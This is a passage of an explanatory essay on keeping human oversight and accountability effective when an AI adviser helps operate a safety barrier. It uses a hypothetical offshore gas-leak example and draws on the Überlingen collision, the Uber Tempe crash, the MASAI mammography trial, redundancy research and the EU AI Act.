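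When the system acts as an "arbiter", it makes the decision and the worker has to explain it. Bank staff told customers that software had refused their loans, often without knowing why. The staff wanted to know which factors had led to the refusal and what the customer could change. Some also wanted a way to add circumstances the system had missed, such as a bankruptcy that followed a natural disaster.

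As a "manager", the system directs the work, or everyone comes to expect that its recommendations will be followed. A recruiting director said that once the recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Workers in this position wanted to see and challenge patterns in the system's decisions over time, such as the same colleague always getting the same station. They also missed the conversations in which they used to ask managers and colleagues questions and negotiate exceptions.

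The recruiting director's experience is the most worrying for a safety barrier. An operator may have full authority to overrule the gas-leak adviser, but agreeing is easier if only operators who disagree have to write a report. The adviser would officially be at Level 1, but in practice it would have much of the authority of Level 2.

The study cannot show how common this is. Each role came mainly from one type of workplace, so Lee and colleagues could not separate the effect of the system's authority from that of working in a hospital or a bank. None of the participants worked in an industrial control room, where operators may be more used to overruling equipment.

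### A role table for the gas platform

A company could define the roles around the gas-leak adviser in a short table. In this example, the shutdown has to start within two minutes of the alarm. The times are invented, and a real company would base them on how quickly gas could spread.

| Question | Who | What they need | Time after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the alarm? | The control-room operator | The raw detector signals next to the model's rating | 45 seconds |
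| Who may overrule the model? | The operator alone if the model rates the alarm false. The operator and the shift supervisor together if it rates the alarm real. | A direct line to the supervisor | 2 minutes |
| Who orders the shutdown? | The operator, without asking permission | A shutdown button within reach | 2 minutes |
| Who acts if they disagree? | The operator, who shuts down unless the supervisor has agreed that the alarm is false | A visible countdown | At 2 minutes |

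The table makes it easier to shut down than to dismiss an alarm, because a missed leak could kill people and a needless shutdown mainly costs money. If the model detects nothing wrong but the operator suspects a leak, the operator can act at once. Dismissing an alarm that the model classifies as real takes two people.

Suppose the company leaves out the last row. One night a detector triggers an alarm and the model rates it as real. The operator has seen the same detector give three false alarms that week and thinks this is another. As the table requires, the operator calls the supervisor, who is dealing with an injured worker and does not answer. The operator has the authority to shut down but does not believe there is a leak, and cannot dismiss the alarm alone, so keeps calling. The supervisor sees the missed calls but assumes the operator would have shut down if the alarm were serious,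 and after six minutes the gas ignites.

The detector, the model and the shutdown button all worked, and both people kept to their written roles. If the last row had been in place, the operator would have shut down after two minutes despite thinking the alarm was false.

If the operator and the model disagree in this way 20 times a year and the supervisor fails to answer in time twice, this default will cause two extra platform shutdowns, both probably needless. Managers have to accept these shutdowns in advance, or operators will learn that following the table gets them into trouble. They also have to make sure that the supervisor is awake and reachable at night, unlike the second controller in Zurich, who was on the duty roster but resting out of earshot.

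### Room to improvise

Fixed roles can also stop people from helping in an emergency. More than two minutes before the Überlingen collision, controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger. They tried to phone Zurich 11 times but could not get through. In theory they could have broadcast a warning to the aircraft on the international emergency frequency, but they did not have the authority to do so without first coordinating with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach. BFU could not determine whether either crew was listening to that frequency, so nobody knows whether a warning would have saved them.

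Critics of rigid roles can also point out that a table covers only the disagreements somebody foresaw. An operator facing an unfamiliar combination of faults may need to do something the table doesn't allow.

The usual reply is that an organisation can specify who has authority while leaving people free to choose their methods. BFU's final recommendation on TCAS partly does this. Under it, pilots must respond to a TCAS instruction immediately, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. This settles what pilots should do when TCAS and the controller conflict, but leaves the crew some judgement about unusual dangers. Before the Überlingen collision, training guidance already expected pilots to start responding within five seconds, which is too little time to debate who is in charge.

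A role can also include authority to act when the normal arrangement breaks down. A rule could have allowed the Karlsruhe controllers to warn the aircraft directly once their calls to Zurich had failed. On the gas platform, anyone who smells gas could be allowed to start the shutdown. The operator could also be allowed to check a doubtful alarm by camera, by radio or with a nearby colleague, as long as the two-minute limit stays in force. A company can test these arrangements with drills in which the supervisor does not answer or the model gives the wrong rating. If operators repeatedly have to depart from the table to control the leak, the company should revise it.

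## Undefined redundancy and safeguards that fail together

Redundancy is a second means of performing a function if the first fails. It only helps if the second means works in the cases where the first does not. On the gas platform, the AI adviser can catch a leak the operator overlooks, the operator can catch one the adviser misjudges, and the shift supervisor can question them both. These safeguards seem to provide plenty of redundancy, but they provide less if they tend to fail together. This tendency is called dependence, and a company can introduce it along with an AI system without anyone deciding to.

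### What a backup needs

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann described how a machine could be more reliable than its parts. Engineers already knew how to duplicate parts. According to *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), his innovation was a system that could recognise when to rely on the duplicates.

A company that writes "the operator backs up the AI" in a procedure still has to answer four questions before it has built that backup. The details here are invented.

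| Question | An answer that leaves a gap | An answer someone can test |
|---|---|---|
| What does the backup cover? | The operator checks the adviser. | The operator looks at the raw signals for every alarm the adviser rates as false. |
| How does anyone learn that the first safeguard has failed? | The operator will notice. | An alert sounds if no rating appears within ten seconds, and technicians feed the adviser a recorded leak every week. |
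| Could one fault disable both? | The operator and the adviser are separate. | A second type of detector, with its own power supply, sends its signal straight to the operator. |
| Who activates the backup? | Someone will take over. | The operator goes back to the raw signals and calls in a named colleague. |

Detecting the failure is often the hardest part, because an adviser that wrongly rates a real leak alarm as false looks the same as one that correctly rates a false alarm. A backup that waits for a signal of failure would therefore never start. The operator has to judge the alarms all the time, just as an aircraft runs all its engines at once instead of keeping one in reserve.

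The decision to switch to a backup can also go wrong. At Kegworth in England in 1989, an airliner crashed after one engine failed and the pilot shut down the other, which was the backup, because the crew had confused the two. Downer points out that engineers can't solve this by adding a backup for every device or person that manages the backups, because each addition would need managing too.

### One cause, two failures

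If a part fails once in 10,000 uses, two such parts should fail together once in 100 million. Engineers multiply failure rates this way to claim levels of reliability that no laboratory test could demonstrate. The calculation is valid only if one part's failure does not make the other's more likely.

Downer's examples show how easily a shared cause breaks that condition. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down because its software produced a number too large to handle. Its identical backup shut down for the same reason, and the rocket broke up. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways jumbo jet over the Indian Ocean, and they restarted only after the aircraft had left the ash cloud. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. On a three-engined Lockheed airliner,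 several engines failed on one flight because the same maintenance staff had left the oil-line seals out of all three.

On the gas platform, the operator and the adviser can also fail from a shared cause, because they rely on the same detectors. Suppose the wind carries the gas away from the detectors in 5 percent of leaks. Both will miss those leaks however well they read the signals, so replacing the adviser with a better model wouldn't help.

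A second AI model could check the first, but two models trained on the same records may have the same gaps, like the two computers on Ariane 5. Engineers try to avoid this by having separate teams build the two parts in different ways. Downer reports that experiments have found this safer than using identical parts, but less safe than multiplying the parts' failure probabilities would predict. Teams with similar training tend to find the same situations difficult.

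### When adding safeguards backfires

A backup can also bring new dangers. In one of Downer's imaginary cases, each aircraft engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a flight, one in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, and the aircraft can fly on any single engine. With two engines, the chance of disaster is 2.8 percent. With four, it rises to 3.9 percent, because the extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they lower the risk of losing all power. For the same reason, an AI adviser that can hide alarms from the operator needs more scrutiny than one that only comments on them.

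People complicate redundancy further because they change their behaviour when they know that someone else is there. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards could make the facilities less secure. Each new guard might be an insider working with the attackers, which could defeat the whole force. Guards might also do less because they expect their colleagues to make up for it, which Sagan calls social shirking. And people who feel better protected may take more risks elsewhere, which he calls overcompensation.

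This kind of overconfidence may have contributed to the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. Downer writes that NASA knew the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters were a problem but was reassured that each had a second seal behind it.

On the gas platform, the developers and the operators could each leave the other to check the adviser. Managers who see two safeguards might also postpone repairs to the detectors.

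Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had published data on how strong these effects are, and that Sagan's results depended heavily on his assumptions. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise work independently, two of them stop 84 percent of attacks, four stop 76 percent and six stop none. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each additional guard multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85. Five guards then stop about 92 percent of attacks, and adding more never reduces that figure to zero.

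Bunn also noted that a larger force makes it possible to require that nobody does a critical task alone. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) later simulated a security system and found support for two of Sagan's three effects, but a simulation also depends on assumptions. Bunn suggested measuring the effects in the mock attacks that nuclear plants already stage. An offshore company could do something similar with simulated leaks.

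### What an imperfect second check is worth

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues for using AI as an extra safeguard. The paper responds to researchers who tested AI models on laboratory hazards and judged them unsafe because none identified more than 70 percent. Radpour argues that a model should be judged by how often it and the person working with it miss the same hazard, rather than by its score alone. If a person misses 20 percent of hazards and an AI misses 30 percent, and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 6 percent (0.20 × 0.30). On the same assumption, if a tired person on a night shift misses 50 percent, adding the AI would reduce the misses to 15 percent.

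Radpour expects human and AI misses to be largely unrelated as long as the AI only advises or audits, because an AI doesn't get tired or develop tunnel vision. Radpour offers no measurements of this, and acknowledges that the most dangerous situation is when people defer uncritically to an AI that is wrong.

Nuclear safety analysts calculate how much such dependence raises the chance of failure with a standard method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which dates from a 1983 handbook for the US nuclear regulator. THERP has five levels of dependence between one task and the next, each with a formula for the chance of failing at the second task once the first has failed. In the table below, the first failure is the AI's and *p* is the person's usual 20 percent chance of missing a hazard.

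| Dependence | Person's chance of missing what the AI missed | Result | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *p* | 20% | 6% |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*) / 20 | 24% | 7.2% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*) / 7 | 31% | 9.4% |
| High | (1 + *p*) / 2 | 60% | 18% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 30% |

The AI helps a great deal when dependence is low or moderate, but most of the benefit is gone when dependence is high. With complete dependence, the pair misses 30 percent of hazards, which is worse than the 20 percent the person would have missed alone. This can happen only if the AI has made the person worse at the job, for instance because they no longer look at anything it has not flagged. The pair does worse than the person alone once the person misses more than two-thirds of the hazards that the AI missed.

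THERP was written for successive human tasks, and its users choose the level of dependence by judgement, so the table illustrates the problem but does not predict how large the effect would be for any real AI system.

All these figures also depend on the person accepting every correct finding from the AI. If the misses are unrelated but the person dismisses half of the AI's correct findings that they had not made themselves, the pair misses 13 percent of hazards instead of 6. Operators who have seen many false alarms could easily behave this way. Both too little and too much trust in the AI therefore reduce the value of the second check.

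The rule for combining the two judgements matters even more. On the gas platform, the 6 percent figure applies if either the operator or the adviser can start the shutdown. If the company requires both to agree, a miss by either prevents the shutdown, and the platform fails to shut down in 44 percent of leaks. Companies may prefer to require agreement because it prevents needless shutdowns. If each of the two wrongly suspected a leak in 10 percent of harmless alarms, letting either start the shutdown would cause one in 19 percent of those alarms, while requiring agreement would cause one in only 1 percent.

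Some evidence suggests that people and AI can do better together. Radpour cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent. Because this result reflects any deference to the AI, it is more informative than a calculation from separate scores for people and AI.

### Engineers who review an AI's hazard analysis

Deference can affect a barrier before anyone has built it. Safety engineers have begun to use language models to draft hazard analyses, which list what could go wrong in a system, and then review the drafts. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that the draft narrows the range of hazards the engineer considers. An engineer may correct every error in the draft and still never consider the hazards it leaves out.

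Siddique describes four mechanisms and gives each an illustrative value:

- **Framing.** The draft sets the categories. If an analysis of a care robot covers collisions and mechanical faults, the reviewer may not think about how a user with dementia would react to a warning signal. The reviewer can still reach 80 percent of the possible hazards.
- **Attention.** Checking a list is a limited task with visible progress, so it crowds out the open-ended search for what is missing. Only 30 percent of the effort goes into that search.
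- **Confidence.** Engineers doubt a hazard that the AI did not list. They keep 70 percent of such findings.
- **Time.** Managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule. Engineers get 60 percent of the time they had before.

Siddique multiplies the four values, which leaves the reviewer with about 10 percent of their normal ability to find hazards. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 85 percent of the hazards, and the AI finds 65 percent. When the engineer reviews the AI's work instead, they find about 9 percent of the hazards it missed. Together they find 68 percent of all the hazards, 17 percentage points less than the engineer would find alone.

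The paper derives a formula for each of three other arrangements and compares the results:

| Arrangement | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| The engineer works without AI | 85% |
| The AI drafts and the engineer reviews | 68% |
| The AI only formats and cross-references | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| The engineer drafts, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

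Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured the four values in safety engineering. Another weakness is that the comparison sets one reviewer against three engineers who work separately. With only one engineer, the formula for separate work gives 84 percent, slightly less than that engineer would find alone. This is impossible because the combined list includes everything the engineer found. The formula counts blind spots shared with the AI on top of the engineer's ordinary misses, although the two overlap.

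The cut in working time applies only to the engineer who reviews a draft. If the engineer who writes first also has 40 percent less time, the result falls from 90 to 67 percent, no better than reviewing. If both have their full time, writing first gives 90 percent, compared with 70 percent for reviewing. By the paper's formulas, writing first is therefore much better as long as managers don't use the AI to justify a shorter schedule.

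The quality of the AI matters too. Siddique says that reviewing an AI's draft becomes as good as working alone once the AI finds 74 percent of hazards, but the paper's formula gives 84 percent. If the AI found 90 percent, the total would rise to 91 percent, more than the unaided engineer finds. The paper's warning therefore becomes weaker as models improve. But with an AI that found 90 percent, the reviewer would add less than one percentage point, so the company would have only one safeguard even though its documents showed two.

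Experiments on deference broadly support the argument. Siddique cites a 2023 field experiment with 758 consultants, in which people with AI did 19 percentage points worse on tasks outside the AI's abilities, although it helped them with other tasks. Another study found that people shift their judgements towards an algorithm's recommendation even when it is only advice. Neither experiment involved hazard analysis or control rooms, and AI models have improved a great deal since 2023. The experiments show that deference can outweigh the benefit of a second opinion, but not how often it does so in safety work.

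### The Uber test vehicle

The fatal Uber crash in Tempe in 2018 also shows a company losing several safeguards one at a time. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes each safeguard and what replaced it.

| Safeguard | What Uber had done before the crash | What remained | What Uber changed by December 2018 |
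|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking | Switched them off whenever its own system drove | Uber's more limited emergency braking | Kept them on during automated driving |
| A second operator in the passenger seat | Removed that operator in autumn 2017 | One operator and a tablet for recording events | Put a second operator back, with a duty to watch the road |
| Hard braking in an emergency | Delayed it for one second, and ruled it out if it could not prevent the crash | The operator, who got no alert when the delay began | Removed the delay and allowed braking to soften an impact |
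| Supervision of the operators | Installed cameras but seldom reviewed the video | Occasional checks, usually after a reported violation | Had a camera system alert operators who looked away, and their supervisors |

Uber had reasons for these choices. Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems. Uber added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking violently for hazards that did not exist. It removed the second operator to run more test vehicles with the same staff.

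The second operator is the clearest example of undefined redundancy. Their job was to monitor the car's path on a laptop and record unusual events. Once a tablet made recording simpler, Uber gave the task to the driver. But a second person in the car can also spot a hazard, and their presence reminds the driver to pay attention. These benefits were not part of the job, so the tablet did not replace them. The driver now had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to do it.

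On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down. Uber's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before it. The system then waited one second, as designed, to let the operator take over, but she was relying on the system. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

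Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with its own safety systems switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo has an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. However, a British research centre reproduced the crash on a test track with the same model of car, which either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably also have had enough time to avoid the pedestrian or slow down, and it named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

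The technical obstacles were also not permanent. Uber later moved its own radar to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority.

### The MASAI trial

In a similar change, many Swedish women have had their mammograms read by one radiologist and AI instead of two radiologists. Screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, but radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could select the images that need a second reader.

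Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or screening with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

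According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the trial's earlier publications found that AI support reduced the reading workload by 44 percent and detected 29 percent more cancers. That reduction means about 1.12 readings per woman instead of two, so roughly one examination in eight still had a second reader.

Finding more cancers doesn't show how many the new arrangement missed, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The AI group had 82 (1.55 per 1,000 women) and the control group had 93 (1.76 per 1,000).

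The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and the result just met that condition. The difference could be due to chance, so the result does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. The evidence on sensitivity is stronger. Screening found 80.5 percent of the cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and it correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups.

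The two safeguards in MASAI were not independent, since the radiologists could see the software's marks. An image that the AI wrongly scored as low-risk also lost its second reader, so a single AI error could weaken both checks. The researchers measured how much this mattered by counting the cancers that the whole arrangement missed and comparing that number with the number missed under the old arrangement.

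They had also defined the second reader's purpose and kept that reader for the images the AI rated as highest risk. A radiologist still examined every image, which is a more active job than watching a car drive itself. Uber removed the second operator from all its cars and had no comparison that could have shown what was lost.

An offshore company can't copy the trial directly. MASAI had to enrol more than 100,000 women to observe 175 interval cancers, and even then the uncertainty was wide. Serious gas leaks are far too rare to study this way, so the company would have to rely on simulated leaks, which are less realistic but can be repeated as often as needed.

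### Keeping safeguards apart

The simplest way to limit deference is to have operators judge each alarm before they see the adviser's rating, which could also keep them involved. Siddique cites research in which designs that made people think first significantly reduced their over-reliance on AI. If either the operator or the adviser suspected a leak, the countdown to shutdown would continue. In an alarm flood, the company might have operators judge first only for alarms from areas where a leak would be most dangerous.

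The company could use the same procedure to measure how far the operators' misses and the adviser's misses depend on each other. Suppose it runs 200 simulated leaks, of which operators miss 40 on their first judgement and the adviser misses 60. If the misses were unrelated, about 12 leaks would be missed by both. If both miss the same 30, the operators are missing half of what the adviser misses, perhaps because the same weak signals mislead both. Comparing the operators' first and final judgements would also show how often they recognised a leak but changed their minds after reading the adviser's rating.

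Making people judge first can't help when the signals are wrong, so the safeguards also need separate sources of information. Aircraft sometimes measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite positioning, because a condition that causes errors in one instrument may not affect the others. A platform could combine ordinary gas detectors with sensors that detect the sound of escaping gas, and send the sound sensors' signal directly to the operator rather than through the adviser. The two would still not be fully independent, since a storm could interfere with both. Norwegian rules require sufficient independence between barriers, so the company would have to look for such shared causes anyway.

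*Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on safety in complex systems, argues that removing a hazard or making it much less likely by other means is more effective than redundancy. On the platform, this could mean replacing a leak-prone pipe joint with a welded one before adding another AI model to monitor the joint for leaks.

Finally, the company has to decide what happens when the AI stops working or meets conditions it was not built for. A fallback state is a condition that is reasonably safe without the AI. Arizona's 2018 rules for driverless cars gave the example of a complete stop. A gas platform can also stop, but stopping at every software fault would be expensive, and managers would soon look for ways around a rule that required it.

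A graded fallback might work better. If the adviser fails, operators treat every gas alarm as real until they have checked the raw signals, and a second operator joins the control room within ten minutes. If nobody can come, the platform reduces production or shuts down. This fallback depends on having a second operator on the platform, so a company loses it if it has used the adviser to justify removing that person from the night shift.

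## Lost accountability and its effect on barriers

A fallback that needs a second operator on the night shift lasts only as long as someone has both the power and a reason to keep that operator there. A manager who won't have to explain what happened to the gas barrier can easily cut the post to save money.

Accountability means having to explain a result to someone who can question the explanation and act on it. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) quotes a definition that Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, wrote for public officials. Under this definition, an official must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the official may face consequences.

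Responsibility for a task is narrower than accountability. On the gas platform, the operator is responsible for judging alarms and technicians are responsible for testing the AI adviser. Neither can answer for whether the whole arrangement would stop a leak from exploding, because neither chose the staffing, the software or the maintenance budget.

Legal liability is different from accountability. It can mean paying compensation, obeying a court order or facing punishment, and Ryan and colleagues point out that someone can be liable without having been at fault. A company can insure itself against liability even if nobody there is accountable for the barrier.

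### Before anything goes wrong

Suppose the technicians' weekly test shows that the adviser now misses recorded leaks it used to catch. They send the results to the software team, which has no money for retraining. The operations manager has money but regards the adviser as the supplier's product. The supplier replies that its contract covers software faults, and that a change in the platform's process caused the problem. Each response is reasonable, but nobody fixes the adviser and it stays in use.

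Someone accountable for the gas barrier would have had to pay for the retraining, take the adviser out of service, or explain why neither was necessary. Ringstad and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by Papagiannidis and colleagues, mention loss of accountability together with unplanned maintenance. The two problems are connected because someone has to request and defend a maintenance budget.

Having the authority to stop an operation does not ensure that people will use it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted in March 1979. The accident began with a clogged pipe that had caused trouble for weeks. The plant's managers had the authority to shut down the reactor to deal with it but chose not to, and apparently nobody pressed them to justify carrying on. An official at the US nuclear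 regulator later said that the industry had neglected valve maintenance and that regulation of it was too weak.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the more people can legitimately escape blame for an accident, the weaker their incentive to prevent one. They expect less effort to go into safety, attention and skill. This is plausible, but they don't measure it, and many people work carefully for reasons other than fear of blame.

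### How accountability gets lost

Companies usually lose accountability by dividing the work until each party answers for only a small part. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate this with an automated car. One company makes the car, a second supplies its digital systems and a third the machine learning, which may use data from other people's driving. Public agencies set the standards, regulate traffic and license the driver. After a crash, each can truthfully say that others contributed too. This problem predates AI, and philosophers call it "the problem of many hands".

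Contracts can make the problem worse, because suppliers often keep data and design details secret to protect their business. Equinor relied on Transocean to assess the operational risks of automated drilling but did not check that it had done so. This shows that a division of work that looks clear in a contract can still leave a gap. Ryan and colleagues also cite a concern that developers will treat bugs in machine learning as inevitable and use them as an excuse. They expect developers in safety-critical work to reduce bugs systematically and document that they have done so.

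Accountability can also be reduced to signing a form. Suppose the operations manager approves each new version of the adviser after reading a one-page summary with an accuracy figure. That figure is based almost entirely on harmless alarms, so the manager cannot tell whether the new version is worse at recognising small leaks. If it is, the form will still show that a responsible person approved it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a similar difficulty for a doctor who uses AI to make a diagnosis and cannot explain the reasons to the patient. The developers may not be able to explain them either.

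People sometimes credit the model with a decision that a person made. Suppose the adviser scores each alarm from 0 to 100 and labels anything below 30 "probably false". Someone chose that threshold, perhaps a developer who had never worked offshore. It was a safety decision, because a threshold of 20 would have caught more leaks but caused more needless shutdowns. If the log entry reads only "the model rated the alarm false", investigators may never ask who chose the threshold or why.

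Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how decisions in public administration have moved from case workers to programmers and data analysts, whose work is harder for outsiders to examine. In some US states, private contractors could not or would not explain the errors their systems made in allocating welfare benefits.

### Blaming the nearest person

When nobody is clearly accountable for a system, blame can still fall on whoever was operating it. Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, while the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

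At Three Mile Island, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had to infer how much cooling water remained from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout, so they concluded that there was too much and switched off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found deeper problems in how the plant worked, but it too wrote that the accident would have been minor without the human failures.

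Elish's second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. The warning sounded again whenever a pilot started to lower the nose, which was the right thing to do. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. US news reports concentrated on the pilots.

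According to Elish, the rules for certifying autopilots encouraged this. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, the failure counts as the pilot's alone. An oil company could accidentally create the same situation if the adviser's specification says that the operator verifies every rating. Every missed leak would then count as the operator's failure, however little time or information the operator had.

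The Uber crash in Tempe had a similar legal outcome. Soon after the crash, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors said in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, and Uber settled with the victim's family out of court. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Ryan and colleagues note that no court tested Uber's liability for its own safety failings.

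Operators aren't always blamed for accidents. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests two reasons. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also could have learned of the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain. Operators may therefore be most at risk of blame just after a highly publicised accident in which they visibly did something wrong.

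Elish chose these cases to illustrate a concept and relied largely on US news coverage, so the cases cannot show how often people are blamed this way. The blame also had some basis, because the operators, the pilots and the Uber driver all made serious mistakes.

Lost accountability harms a barrier mainly after an incident. If the inquiry stops at the operator, the company may retrain or replace that person and leave the next one with the same screen, workload and AI adviser. Gilroy and colleagues found that offshore leak investigations tend to make the opposite mistake and concentrate on equipment. Both kinds of inquiry can miss the managers who set the staffing and the budget.

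Expecting blame could also make operators check the adviser more or less carefully, and it is hard to predict which. Some might check more because they will have to defend a missed leak, while others might follow the adviser because "the system said so" is easier to defend than their own mistake. Elish's cases do not show which effect is stronger. A company could investigate this in a simulator by telling half of its crews that they will have to explain their decisions afterwards, then comparing how often each half looks at the raw signals and catches wrong ratings.

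### Does AI create a new gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn from their surroundings create a "responsibility gap". In his view, a person can be responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it, and learning makes this very difficult or impossible. Nobody can then fairly be blamed for what the machine does, so society must either accept the gap or do without such machines.

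Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias described only one of at least four gaps. The examples on the right apply these gaps to the gas platform.

| Gap | What is missing | Possible form on the gas platform |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom others can fairly blame | The adviser misreads a leak in a way that nobody could have predicted. |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to one another | The operator cannot tell the supervisor why the adviser's rating seemed right. |
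| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | The regulator uses AI to choose which platforms to inspect and cannot explain why it left this one out. |
| Active responsibility | People who know what safety requires of them and are able and motivated to do it | The developers think their only job is to reduce needless shutdowns. |

The gap in active responsibility matters most for a barrier because it exists before an accident. It can arise in two ways, which need different remedies. Some people do not know that they have an obligation, such as a technology manager who believes that limiting a product's harmful effects is someone else's job. Others know about their obligation but lack the training to meet it, or the strength to resist pressure from their superiors, so reminding them of it would achieve little.

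The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller doubt that this problem is new. Bridges and buildings sometimes collapse when no one is to blame, and society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They would accept AI on similar terms if it reduces the overall risk, minimises the risk to each person and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are unavoidable and acceptable. But they reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas its meaning for AI is in dispute. Ryan and colleagues likewise found little agreement, and little evidence, on what counts as good practice in developing safe machine learning, despite the many standards.

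*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise concepts, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* challenges the pessimists and takes a more optimistic view of AI.

Even on Simpson and Müller's view, someone has to decide how many missed leaks are tolerable, take precautions and check that they work. If nobody on the platform has that job, there is an accountability problem, whether or not philosophers agree that AI has created a new kind of gap.

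### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, from deployers, who use it in their work. An oil company that builds its own AI adviser for use in its operations is both a provider and a deployer.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. The article mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

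Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

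These duties match several weaknesses on the Norwegian rigs, but they do not require one person to answer for a barrier. A company could name the night-shift operator as the overseer. That operator might have the authority to reject the adviser's ratings, but no budget to retrain the adviser and no say over staffing.

Ringstad and colleagues make the broader criticism that the Act's concept of risk is mostly about threats to people's rights and to social values, so it may cover only a narrow part of the risk in an industry where the main concern is a major accident.

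It is also uncertain whether the gas-leak adviser would count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of gas, but lawyers could disagree about whether an offshore production platform is part of that supply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrows the definition of a safety component. The definition now excludes systems used solely for purposes such as efficiency or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier could therefore not avoid the rules merely by describing the adviser as a way to prevent needless shutdowns.

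The same amendments postponed the high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | New date of application |
|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's own list, such as critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

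For most systems on the market by then, the duties apply only if the design changes significantly. An AI adviser that a company installed in 2026 could therefore operate for years without being subject to them, and it is unclear whether yearly retraining would count as a design change.

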